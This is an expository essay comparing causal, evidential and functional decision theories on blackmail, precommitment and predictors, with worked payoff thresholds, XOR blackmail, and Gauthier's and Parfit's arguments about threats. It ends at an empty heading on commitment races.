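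The agent doesn't need to rewrite itself to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein remove the option to self-modify and apply a formal version of UDT to the problem. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst (0, −100, −150) and looks for a proof that some policy leads to each. Because the researcher targets agents that pay, it cannot prove that paying leads to 0, but it can prove that refusing does, since the researcher's copy of the algorithm would also refuse. The search stops there and the agent refuses.

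Of these cases, retro blackmail most closely matches the fear that it is too late to commit. A prediction based on the CDT agent's past does trap it, and the agent sees no use in committing now. But the trap requires a blackmailer who has the victim's exact code and can compute its response. Nobody has such a record of a human being, and old messages and forum posts are a much rougher guide. Even the trapped agent loses only the money it pays. The virus never activates, because the researcher chose a victim who would pay.

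### FDT's formula and mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares put the same reasoning into a formula that differs only slightly from the one for CDT. The two rules are:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[ V | do(Act = a), Obs = x ]

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[ V | do(F = a) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- P is the set of probabilities the agent gives to the ways the world might be.
- G is a diagram in which arrows show what depends on what.
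- x is what the agent has observed, and Obs = x means that the agent takes this observation as given.
- a is an act the agent could choose, and argmaxₐ picks the a that makes the expression after it largest.
- V is the utility of the outcome, and E is its average, weighted by probability.
- do(…) sets one variable to a chosen value, updates everything that the arrows in G lead to from there, and leaves the rest alone.
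- Act is the agent's physical act.
- F is the output of the FDT procedure itself when its inputs are P, G and x. (Yudkowsky and Soares write it as FDT with its inputs underlined.)

F makes the second formula refer to itself, but this is harmless because the agent can have a variable for the answer to a calculation before it knows the answer.

The formulas differ in two ways. A CDT agent imagines changing its act, while an FDT agent imagines changing the output of its procedure. In the FDT agent's diagram, arrows run from that output to both its act and any competent prediction of the act. The CDT agent also holds its observation fixed, while for the FDT agent the observation only determines which question the procedure is answering, such as what to do on receiving a blackmail letter. The FDT agent can therefore compare a world in which the letter came with one in which it never did. Yudkowsky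 and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once, but they think the choice of version matters only in some problems with several agents.

"Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" applies the formula to a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it, and it will publish the information unless the agent pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. She predicts the agent perfectly and runs the program only if she expects payment. The program sends the agent a letter when it starts, and the agent has just received one.

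To evaluate paying, the FDT agent sets F to "pay". The arrow from F to the prediction means that the blackmailer expects payment and runs the program, so the agent loses $1,000. It then sets F to "refuse". The blackmailer expects a refusal and never runs the program, so the agent loses nothing. The FDT agent therefore refuses. A CDT agent keeps the running program fixed in both calculations, compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, and pays. An EDT agent also pays.

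Yudkowsky and Soares point out that precommitment takes foresight and can cost money, and that an agent following FDT doesn't need it. Even while holding the letter, the agent isn't tempted to switch to CDT, because it reasons that an agent prepared to switch would receive more letters. The best policy in advance is also the best act under threat for an FDT agent, unlike for the victim in the ordinary blackmail game.

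Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends entirely on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. They grant that a mind reader could punish people for following FDT, and that no theory is safe from such punishment. They have no formal definition of fairness and no proof that FDT is the best theory even in fair problems. A blackmailer who punishes people for refusing sets a fair problem, but the problem is unfair if the blackmailer punishes people for never having made a vow, whatever they would do when threatened. FDT offers no protection in that case, though it is hard to see what the blackmailer would gain, since a blackmailer benefits only through what the victims do.

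### How accurate the predictor has to be

The predictor does not have to be perfect. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a mechanical blackmailer who mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability 0.0009. A policy of refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses even with the letter in its hand, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will now cost it a million dollars. (Schwarz and other critics regard this as plainly irrational.)

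The agent pays if the blackmailer's error rate is above 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an example of such a rate, but they probably meant 0.11%, because refusing at 0.011% would cost only $110 on average. In either case, FDT recommends refusing blackmailers who predict well enough, rather than refusing every threat.

How accurate the blackmailer's predictions must be for refusing to be the better policy depends on the victim's losses. In the blackmail game at the start, a threatened victim loses 20 by paying and 50 by refusing. Suppose that the blackmailer threatens only those it expects to pay, and that its predictions are right with probability q for payers and refusers alike. Someone whose policy is to pay is threatened with probability q and loses 20q on average. Someone whose policy is to refuse is threatened only by mistake, with probability 1 − q, and loses 50(1 − q) on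 average. Refusing is better when 50(1 − q) is less than 20q, which happens when q is above 50/70, or about 71%. At 80% accuracy, a payer loses 16 on average and a refuser loses 10. At 60%, the payer loses 12 and the refuser 20.

In general, the threshold is the loss from refusing divided by the sum of the two losses.

| Case | Loss from paying | Loss from refusing | Refusing is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
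| Counterfactual blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 60% |
| Basic blackmail game | 20 | 50 | 71% |
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% |

The worse the punishment is compared with the demand, the more accurate the predictor must be for refusal to make sense. If an agent loses 1,000,000 when punished and 500 when it complies, as in the earlier illustration, the threshold is 99.95% accuracy. This requirement is a problem for anyone who wants to dismiss Roko's basilisk by appealing to FDT alone, since the basilisk's punishment is supposed to be enormous.

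But these thresholds assume that the victim complies only after a threat arrives. In acausal blackmail no threat arrives, so people who comply lose something whether or not any blackmailer exists. People who refuse lose something only if a blackmailer exists and wrongly predicted that they would comply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the blackmailer has a 1% chance of existing. If complying means a loss of 20 and the threatened punishment a loss of 50, refusing is better however inaccurate the blackmailer's predictions are, because a refuser loses at most 0.5 on average. If the losses are 500 and 1,000,000, refusing is better when the predictions are more than 95% accurate.

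The 71% figure also depends on the blackmailer sparing everyone it expects to refuse. That is reasonable in the cases from Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, where following through hurts the blackmailer as much as the victim. The mechanical blackmailer would gain $1,000 or lose $1,000,000, so she should act only if she is more than 99.9% sure of payment. In the basic game, the blackmailer loses just 1 by following through, so a threat is worthwhile if the chance of payment is above 1 in 21. Suppose this blackmailer initially thinks half of all people would pay, and its predictions are 80% accurate. Someone it predicts will refuse still has a 20% chance of paying, so it threatens them as well. It will leave predicted refusers alone only if its accuracy is above 20/21, or about 95%. Refusal is therefore a good policy only against a much better predictor when the blackmailer has little to lose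 by following through.

Newcomb's problem has a similar threshold. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests learning programs on a version in which the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. Taking only the opaque box earns more on average if the predictor is more than 55% accurate. The programs, which plan for the worst of a range of probability distributions, consistently chose the best policy. They had full information about the rewards, however, so the experiment does not show how an agent could learn that a prediction depends on its policy.

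### The missing account of logical dependence

The examples from Yudkowsky and Soares all assume that someone has already drawn the diagram G, with an arrow from the agent's decision procedure to the blackmailer's prediction. This arrow represents logical dependence, a form of acausal dependence in which two things turn out alike because both come from the same calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding such arrows by observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory, FDT. Causal arrows are easier to find because one can run a randomised trial. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT "has an epistemic problem", because nobody can say even in principle how its followers would learn what they need to know.

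Part of the difficulty is recognising when two agents are running the same calculation. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could tell that an opponent runs its algorithm if the opponent's code is in another programming language or deliberately obscure. Partial matches are harder still, since an opponent might do what the agent does only 80% of the time, or base its choices on an imperfect model of the agent. A blackmailer's model of a human would presumably be imperfect too.

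The other part is working out what would follow if a calculation had a different answer. Supposing that a program that always refuses outputs "pay" is a contradiction, like supposing that 6288 + 1048 equals 7,000, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. This can lead the formal version of UDT that refused in retro blackmail to a wrong answer. Soares and Fallenstein give it a program that always picks Low, which is worth 1, when it could have picked Medium for 2 or High for 3. Because the program provably never picks Medium, one can also prove that picking Medium would yield 3, so the procedure may name Medium as the best choice. It avoids this mistake when it evaluates its own choices, but Soares and Fallenstein do not think that this settles what "would have happened" means.

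They also describe a game in which this version of UDT yields too easily. Two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. A human who trusts the UDT agent to predict their choice writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, and earns less because it is the better predictor. An agent that refuses blackmail perfectly in one formal problem can therefore yield to a stubborn opponent in another. The same weakness appears in commitment races, where each side tries to commit before the other.

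Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, defend FDT but concede that it needs a better theory of such impossible suppositions. The problem may be smaller for people than for programs. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that it arises only for agents who are certain which function describes their decision-making. People almost never have that certainty. Someone who asks what would have happened if their way of deciding had led them to pay can be imagining a slightly different way of deciding, which involves no contradiction. Programs that can read their own code may not be able to avoid the contradiction this way. Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks the problem is solvable even for them, though which solution is best remains open.

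This removes the paradox for a human victim but leaves open the practical question of how much a particular blackmailer's prediction would have changed if the victim had decided differently. Some forum writers have tried to define this link between decision and prediction directly. *Operationalizing FDT*, for example, proposes a logical version of the do(…) operation. Others avoid defining it. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* sets aside impossible suppositions. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes that what an agent expects to happen if it takes an action should match what it would expect on learning that it had taken it, but does not yet offer a worked-out theory that guarantees this.

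MacDermott and colleagues suggest a similar substitute, a version of EDT that selects policies. It needs only ordinary statistical associations between policies and outcomes, and they think it is probably adequate for most purposes. It should also refuse in retro blackmail, since an agent's policy of refusing is strong evidence that a copy has the same policy.

Recent research has mostly replaced logical dependence with the more familiar notions of correlation and causation. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions along with everything else. They reason as EDT recommends, so the link between their choices and other agents' choices is a correlation they can learn. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) includes the theory an agent follows as a variable in an ordinary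 causal model, so that a prediction can be an effect of that theory. The modeler still has to decide which causal arrows to include. Sjölander then judges theories by what would happen if a whole population had to follow them.

The gap weakens the case for refusing, but it also weakens the thesis. A refusal deters a blackmailer only if the blackmailer's prediction depends on what the victim decides. If the prediction doesn't depend on that decision, refusing offers no protection, but failing to precommit cannot have attracted the threat either.

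## The views of causal and evidential decision theory

Nobody can yet explain how a prediction depends on a later decision, but followers of CDT do not need an explanation, because they think a rational choice should ignore any such dependence. They reason that a separate being has already made its prediction, or will act somewhere the agent cannot influence, so it will do the same thing whatever the agent chooses now. On this view, failing to precommit can cause someone to suffer only if others would have learned of the commitment and acted differently because of it.

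### What a commitment can cause

The mayor who broadcasts a hypnosis session meets this condition, because the blackmailers are watching. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) describes a version of Newcomb's problem that does not meet it, because the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. Even a CDT agent that can bind itself perfectly cannot influence the prediction, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

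A blackmailer in another universe is also beyond a person's causal influence. Suppose someone thinks such a blackmailer will punish them with probability r. The punishment would be a loss of 50, and complying would be a loss of 20. A follower of CDT keeps r the same when comparing the options, so refusing has an expected loss of 50r, with or without a vow, and complying has an expected loss of 20 + 50r. Under CDT, failing to precommit therefore does not cause the suffering, though the suffering is still likely if r is high.

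This reassurance does not cover a future blackmailer, because refusing today could cause the blackmailer to carry out the punishment later. A follower of CDT who dismisses that threat needs another reason, usually that the blackmailer would by then gain nothing from punishing people.

The reassurance also fails for people who think they may already be copies inside the blackmailer's simulation. A copy's refusal would directly cause its punishment, so CDT treats this as an ordinary threat. If a copy loses 500 by complying, punishment would mean a loss of 1,000,000, and complying would certainly prevent it, CDT recommends complying once the chance of being such a copy is above 1 in 2,000. CDT protects people less well here than FDT, which would also consider that a policy of refusing gives the blackmailer less reason to make copies. But the outcome depends on what the copy does now, so an earlier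 vow matters only if it changes that action.

### Schwarz's objection to refusing

Once a blackmailer has sent a letter, CDT recommends paying if that leaves the victim better off than refusing. In Schwarz's extreme example, the victim can escape ruin by paying one dollar once. Under FDT the victim should refuse if the blackmailer predicts well enough, because people who would refuse seldom receive such letters. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to someone who already has a letter, because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for them.

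Yudkowsky and Soares reply by averaging over all the situations a policy leads to, including the many in which no letter comes. This also limits how often Schwarz's example can arise. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and that anyone who would pay is sure to get a letter. Refusing to pay $1 is then the better policy only if refusers receive mistaken threats less than once in a million times. James, a commenter on Schwarz's post, made the related point that followers of FDT will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz agreed that they might, but replied that a blackmailer could still be reliable enough that FDT would recommend ruin over losing a dollar. He is right, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept such recommendations.

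The disagreement is partly about how to measure success. Schwarz compares people who face the same choice, and among people who have received the letter, those who pay do far better. Yudkowsky and Soares compare policies, so they also count the letters that people avoid receiving by being disposed to refuse. Schwarz grants that an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent should count those letters too, but denies that the best design determines what the agent ought to do once someone has threatened it.

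Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claims for FDT to fair problems. Schwarz answers that a follower of CDT could call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because the payoff depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly object to the main argument for CDT, that taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. They say this holds only if one imagines the choice changing while the prediction stays the same, which is CDT's own method of evaluating alternatives. Neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, as Schwarz admits.

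Another commenter quoted a reply by dxu, a LessWrong user, who argued, much as Soares and Fallenstein did, that the person holding the letter might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, whereas Schwarz was sure he was real. The reply has some force, but only if the blackmailer predicts by running a simulation detailed enough to have experiences.

The comments also contain an example in which CDT protects someone from an odd demand. As Schwarz reconstructs it, a woman gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that on Monday she worked out whether FDT would recommend returning the $9, and that she would have given him only $10 if it did not. Under FDT, Fred compares $11 with $10 and returns the $9. Under CDT, he keeps it because he already has the $20. Being the sort of person who returns the money earned Fred an extra dollar if her story is true, but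 cost him $9 if it is false. A follower of CDT does not need to know whether the story is true, which is an advantage when it concerns a distant being that nobody can question.

### Resisting blackmail within CDT

CDT agents can also be hard to blackmail if they care about something besides the money. Schwarz suggests a victim with a strong sense of pride, who would rather bring the blackmailer down than submit. For this victim, refusing has the best effects, and a blackmailer who knows that will look for someone else. Schwarz would build a successful agent by changing its desires and leaving it to follow CDT.

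Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, describes an agent that can deliberately lower its own utility for any outcome it chooses, but can never raise it. Making a promise is a mild version of this power if breaking the promise would leave one worse off. In the basic blackmail game, a promise not to pay that adds 31 to the loss from paying would raise that loss from 20 to 51. The loss from refusing is 50, so refusing becomes the better act even after a threat.

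A CDT agent would drop an ordinary policy of refusing once threatened, but Pruss's agent can't cancel the penalty, because it can't raise its utility again. It has no reason to make itself pay by lowering its utility for refusing as well, because it would then lose 51 instead of 50. But CDT recommends setting up the penalty only if potential blackmailers will take notice.

None of this gives an uncommitted person a reason to comply with acausal blackmail. Followers of CDT will ignore a blackmailer who is causally out of reach unless they take seriously the possibility that they are a copy. Followers of FDT will also refuse to comply.

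### Whether a useful disposition makes its acts rational

Philosophers argued about this long before FDT. Schwarz points out that FDT closely resembles an earlier proposal by David Gauthier, who held that an act can be rational because it comes from a disposition worth having. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier develops a later version of the idea using a story about two farmers. One farmer's crops ripen a week before the neighbour's. The neighbour will help with the harvest only if the farmer gives a sincere assurance of help in return, and can tell when an assurance is insincere. But the farmer is about to retire to Florida, so will gain nothing by returning the favour. A farmer who expects to break the assurance cannot give it sincerely, so both will harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that keeping the assurance is rational, because the farmer does better by giving and keeping it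 than by giving none.

Threats usually fail the same test. Suppose the two farmers share a lane, and one threatens to stop maintaining it if the other stops helping. If the other stops anyway, letting the lane decay leaves the threatener worse off than if there had been no threat. Gauthier therefore thinks it is normally irrational to carry out a failed threat, so he gave up his earlier defence of deterrence. He makes an exception for a general policy of threatening whose gains outweigh the losses from carrying out the threats that fail. But he thinks no rational policy can include what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the threatener if it failed. He adds that the rational response to a would-be threatener may be a policy of threat resistance.

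One can apply Gauthier's test to a victim whose refusal policy has just failed to prevent a threat. In the basic game, refusing now costs 50. Without the policy, the victim would have paid 20 this time and another 20 for each earlier threat that the policy deterred. If it deterred two or more, the victim would have lost at least 60 without it, so refusing passes the test. If it never deterred anything, the policy has turned out to be a mistake and the victim should pay. With a worse punishment, the policy must already have deterred more threats for refusing to pass.

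This gives someone who never made the commitment no special reason to refuse. In Gauthier's theory, such reasons come from intentions the agent has formed, and an agent who formed no such intention should do whatever is best now. That usually means paying if the agent has received a blackmail letter, but it means carrying on as before if the agent has only imagined a distant blackmailer.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, denies that an act is rational just because it was rational to acquire the disposition to do it. In his example, two people share a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who carries out threats even at great personal cost, and tries to enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb. The other becomes a threat-ignorer, who ignores threats whatever the cost, which makes threatening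 them pointless. Then the threat-fulfiller has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless the other hands over a coconut. Parfit agrees that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer, but thinks it would be irrational to ignore this threat and die rather than give up the coconut.

Gauthier once accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational, since the islander had good reason to acquire the disposition. He later added the condition that the islander must still have reason to believe that acquiring it made life go better. Parfit responds by changing the story so that the disposition saved the islander's life some time ago and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition was clearly beneficial, so Gauthier's revised principle still implies that the islander should ignore the threat and die, even though rescuers have arrived.

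Parfit suggests that Gauthier could ask instead whether the disposition is beneficial at the time of acting. The islander could then hand over the coconut. But people could also break promises as soon as they had received the benefit, which Gauthier wanted to rule out.

In another of Parfit's examples, a man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber will see no point in threatening him. Taking the drug is rational. While it affects him, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber saw him take the drug, so burning the manuscripts does nothing to convince him that the man is irrational. If every act that came from a useful disposition were rational, burning the manuscripts would be rational too.

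The burning does not count against FDT, because an FDT agent would do such a thing only if someone's prediction of it brought a benefit. The coconut is more of a problem. If the lapse was rare enough, FDT recommends refusing, as in Schwarz's example, because predictable refusal prevented other threats.

On Parfit's island, failing to precommit also invites threats, because the threat-fulfiller can see that they will work on an islander who hasn't become a threat-ignorer. This depends on the two people being able to read each other. Someone worried about a distant blackmailer can't show it anything or see whether it is a threat-fulfiller. If a threat did arrive, an uncommitted person could give in without being irrational, on Parfit's view.

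### Agents who cannot bind themselves

Defenders of CDT and EDT could say that the fault lies with agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham discusses a defence of this kind by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), which uses a puzzle called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end after two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10.

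Taking any single piece doesn't change whether Eve takes finitely or infinitely many, so both CDT and EDT recommend taking each one. Eve therefore takes them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had eaten nothing. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that the puzzle shows how useful it is to be able to bind oneself, not that the theories are wrong.

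Meacham objects that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, because she has more options. If every theory led the unbound Eve to disaster, her inability might be a good excuse. But a theory can avoid the disaster by recommending that agents do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do. Meacham calls this committal decision theory. It gives every complete strategy CS, a rule covering all the decisions the agent might face, a score:

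CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ)

Each wᵢ is a way the world might be, and iu(wᵢ) is its utility according to the agent's initial preferences. ic(wᵢ : CS) is the agent's initial probability for that world on the supposition that they follow the strategy. The agent does what the highest-scoring strategy prescribes for the present situation. Like UDT, the rule scores strategies from a standpoint before the agent's observations.

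Committal decision theory does not require willpower, foresight or a past commitment. It gives the same advice to people who never made a vow as to people who made one years ago. But its advice depends on whether the supposition in its formula is read evidentially or causally. On the evidential reading, following a strategy of refusal is evidence that an accurate blackmailer foresaw it. On the causal reading, the strategy makes no difference to a blackmailer the agent could never have influenced, so the rule fails to deter that blackmailer, much as CDT does in retro blackmail.

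Meacham thinks the existence of such rules counts against CDT and EDT, but acknowledges that these rules have strange consequences too. In one example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Committal decision theory recommends going, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. A similar problem arises for people who doubt that they would keep to a policy of refusing blackmail, since the theory evaluates the policy as if they would keep to it.

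### XOR blackmail

EDT agents do well in many of these problems if they can bind themselves early enough. For instance, when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, such an agent binds itself, before seeing what the boxes contain, to take only one. Agents who can't bind themselves may act badly once they have news to respond to. Soares and Fallenstein demonstrate this with a case they call evidential blackmail, now better known as XOR blackmail. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two things is true.

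An artificial agent has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for honesty finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts perfectly whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message if exactly one of these is true:

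- There is no scandal, and the agent will pay.
- There is a scandal, and the agent will not pay.

The message explains this procedure and asks for the $100 million, but does not reveal which of the two is true. The researcher has no power over the scandal and does not threaten to cause one.

An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there must be no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there must be a scandal and it loses $150 million. It pays because paying is better news than refusing. The table compares paying and refusing as policies, evaluated before anyone knows whether there is a scandal.

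| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | message comes, agent loses $100 million | no message, agent loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse | no message, agent loses nothing | message comes, agent loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

The paying policy loses an average of $100.2 million (0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million). The refusing policy loses an average of $0.6 million (0.004 × $150 million). The chance of a scandal is 0.4% under both policies, so paying costs an extra $99.6 million on average without making a scandal less likely.

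A policy can change which messages someone receives, and what they mean, without changing the harm. Here, a payer receives a message 99.6% of the time, and it is always good news, while a refuser receives one 0.4% of the time, and it is always bad news. Anyone reassured by a sign of safety therefore has to check whether the policy makes the harm less likely or only produces the sign. Someone who complies with an imagined blackmailer because compliant people seem to be safe may be making the EDT agent's mistake.

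CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a version that replaces the scandal with a possible termite infestation. If a CDT agent that had termites and refused to pay were asked what would have happened had it paid, it would answer that the letter would still have come and the money would have been wasted. This implies that a perfect predictor would have been wrong. An FDT agent in the same position would answer that no letter would have come, but the termites would still have been there.

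### How defenders of EDT can reply

Defenders of EDT can question the table's comparison of policies. Among agents who have received the message, those who pay do better than those who refuse, losing $100 million instead of $150 million. Schwarz defends CDT with a similar comparison, looking only at people who already hold a blackmail letter. The weakness of this reply is that, in the 99.6% of cases where nothing is wrong, agents receive the message because they are willing to pay.

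An older reply is the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed for a problem called the smoking lesion, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking does not cause cancer. EDT seems to recommend not smoking, since smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Eells answers that people who notice the desire already have that evidence, so smoking gives them no further evidence. Schwarz adds that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have argued convincingly that medical problems in which EDT goes wrong would have to be highly unusual. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves recommend dropping the smoking lesion as a confused example.

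The termite version was designed to resist the tickle defence, and it does. However well an EDT agent knows its own motives, the letter is true, so paying is still evidence that there are no termites. Reconsidering once it expects to pay doesn't help the agent either, because paying still looks like better news than refusing.

EDT's defenders have a stronger reply, which is that the blackmail works only if the researcher is extremely accurate. Suppose that the researcher predicts correctly 99% of the time, whatever the agent does. A refuser then receives the message either when there is a scandal and the researcher predicted correctly (0.004 × 0.99, or 0.396%), or when there is no scandal and the researcher made a mistake (0.996 × 0.01, or 0.996%). Only about 28% of the refuser's messages therefore accompany a scandal, and the expected loss from refusing is about $43 million. Paying costs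 at least $100 million, so the EDT agent refuses. With these figures, the agent pays only if the researcher is right more than about 99.8% of the time. Nobody can predict a human being's decisions that well, so XOR blackmail is a weaker objection to following EDT in ordinary life than to EDT as an ideal theory.

A defender of EDT can also have the agent compare its options earlier. An agent that could bind itself before any message arrived would choose to refuse, since learning that its policy was to refuse would be much better news than learning that its policy was to pay. The version of EDT that selects policies, which MacDermott and colleagues suggested as a substitute for FDT, gives the same result without any binding.

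Meacham describes a betting problem from Arntzenius (2008) in which timing matters in the same way. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether the bet they are about to place will win. An EDT agent always backs the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing bet costs less. It can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A CDT agent backs the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. An EDT agent would also back the Yankees if it could bind itself before hearing the predictions.

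This problem does not arise in acausal blackmail, because the victim receives no message. Like someone facing the opaque box in Newcomb's original problem, the victim has not seen what the other party decided. If the blackmailer predicts accurately and leaves refusers alone, deciding to refuse is good news even for an ordinary EDT agent, and equally good whether or not the agent vowed beforehand to refuse. Not having made a vow would be bad news only if it made a later refusal less likely, or if the blackmailer punished people for not making one.

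## Whether a refusal policy holds against a blackmailer who also commits

Refusing protects people only from blackmailers who leave refusers alone. A blackmailer who foresees a refusal could still commit to threatening everyone and carrying out the threat whenever a victim refuses, and then a policy of refusing would gain the victim nothing.

### The crime boss's video

In the LessWrong question about the hypnotised mayor, a blackmailer later commits too. The livestreamed hypnosis works so well that every newly elected mayor copies it. One candidate, about to win, knows that the local crime boss has damaging secrets about them but isn't worried, because they plan to see the hypnotist on their first day in office. On election night the boss sends them a video of a hypnotist giving the boss an unbreakable suggestion to blackmail the new mayor, even if the mayor can no longer give in.

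Hypnosis left the first mayor unable to pay, which removed that column from the payoff table. The boss's hypnosis removes the row with no threat, so the new mayor is certain to be threatened and will lose 20 by paying or 50 by refusing. Being hypnotized to refuse would guarantee the larger loss, so the mayor cancels the appointment and pays.

Parfit's threat-ignorer avoided this problem only because the other islander had not announced that she would keep making threats even if he began to ignore them, an omission Parfit calls foolish.

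FDT's advice to the mayor is more complicated, because the boss's visit to the hypnotist may itself have depended on the mayor's policy. The visit was worthwhile only if the boss expected the mayor to pay after seeing the video. If he expected this because he had predicted this mayor accurately, a mayor disposed to refuse even after seeing the video would never have received one. But the boss may have gone ahead without considering this mayor, perhaps because other victims had always paid. In that case no policy of the mayor's could have stopped him, and refusing only leaves the mayor 30 worse off. A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation*, a LessWrong post about a similar case, suggests giving in only to blackmailers who would threaten even someone certain to refuse and whom nobody deliberately made that way. This advice is sensible but hard for a victim to follow, because the video looks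 the same in either case.

The crime boss is also a problem for the thesis. Its fourth premise was that if the person had committed to refuse, the blackmailer would have left them alone. A blackmailer bound to threaten everyone would have threatened them anyway, so their failure to commit makes no difference. The thesis survives only if committing early enough would have stopped the blackmailer from binding itself, so it depends heavily on what "early enough" means.

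### Both sides as programs

Someone answering the LessWrong question proposed replacing the boss and the mayor with short programs that have access to each other's code. Suppose that the boss runs one of these:

- **Unconditional:** threaten.
- **Conditional:** work out what the mayor's program does when threatened. If it pays, threaten. Otherwise, don't.

And the mayor runs one of these:

- **Unconditional:** refuse.
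- **Conditional:** read the boss's program. If it is the conditional one, refuse. If it is the unconditional one, pay.

With the payoffs of the basic blackmail game, the four pairings turn out as follows.

| | Mayor unconditional | Mayor conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Boss unconditional | threat, refusal and follow-through: boss −1, mayor −50 | threat and payment: boss +20, mayor −20 |
| Boss conditional | no threat: both 0 | no threat: both 0 |

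Two of these pairings are stable, meaning that neither side would do better by changing only its own program. In one, the boss threatens unconditionally and the mayor's conditional program pays. In the other, the mayor refuses unconditionally and the boss's conditional program leaves the mayor alone. Each side prefers to be the unconditional one if the other adapts, but if neither adapts, both get their worst outcome.

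The person who proposed the programs concluded that committing to blackmail and committing to refuse are logically symmetric, because what a program's outputs stand for is arbitrary. That is true of the code but not of the payoffs. In this game, the boss loses 1 in a clash and the mayor loses 50, so the boss can risk a clash much more often.

The mayor's conditional program reads the boss's code without running it. If each program instead ran the other to predict what it would do, the boss's program would start the mayor's, which would start the boss's again, and so on forever. Neither program would produce an output, so there would be no threat and no refusal.

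Programs can sometimes avoid this loop by looking for proofs about each other. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) studies such programs and traces the idea to Binmore (1987). The simplest is FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can also prove the statement. If it were provable that two FairBots cooperate with each other, each would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By the theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and the two FairBots do cooperate.

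A blackmailer and a victim want different outcomes, unlike the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, who are both happy to settle on cooperation. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to prevent threats, considers a blackmailer and a victim who can simulate each other perfectly and finds no obvious winner. The blackmailer might foresee a refusal and give up, but the victim might just as plausibly foresee an unshakeable threat and give in.

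*The Blackmail Equation* describes what a blackmailer needs to win. A baron wants a countess to pay him 10 to keep quiet about their affair, which would leave each of them 100 worse off if he revealed it. He considers how she would respond to four tactics. She has no reason to pay if he will reveal the affair whatever she does, keep quiet whatever she does, or reveal it only if she pays. She pays if he will reveal it only when she doesn't, so he picks that tactic. The potential damage to himself doesn't deter him because he expects her to pay.

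This works because the countess takes the baron's tactic as a fixed fact while he works out how she will respond to it. Yudkowsky, whose model the post presents, calls the baron's position a superior epistemic vantage. Two agents cannot both have this vantage over each other, and the commenters disagreed about how an agent gets it. One wrote, "Who precommits first wins." Another replied that there is no "first", since an agent's source code already settles what it will do, and all it can do later is reveal this.

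### Commitment races

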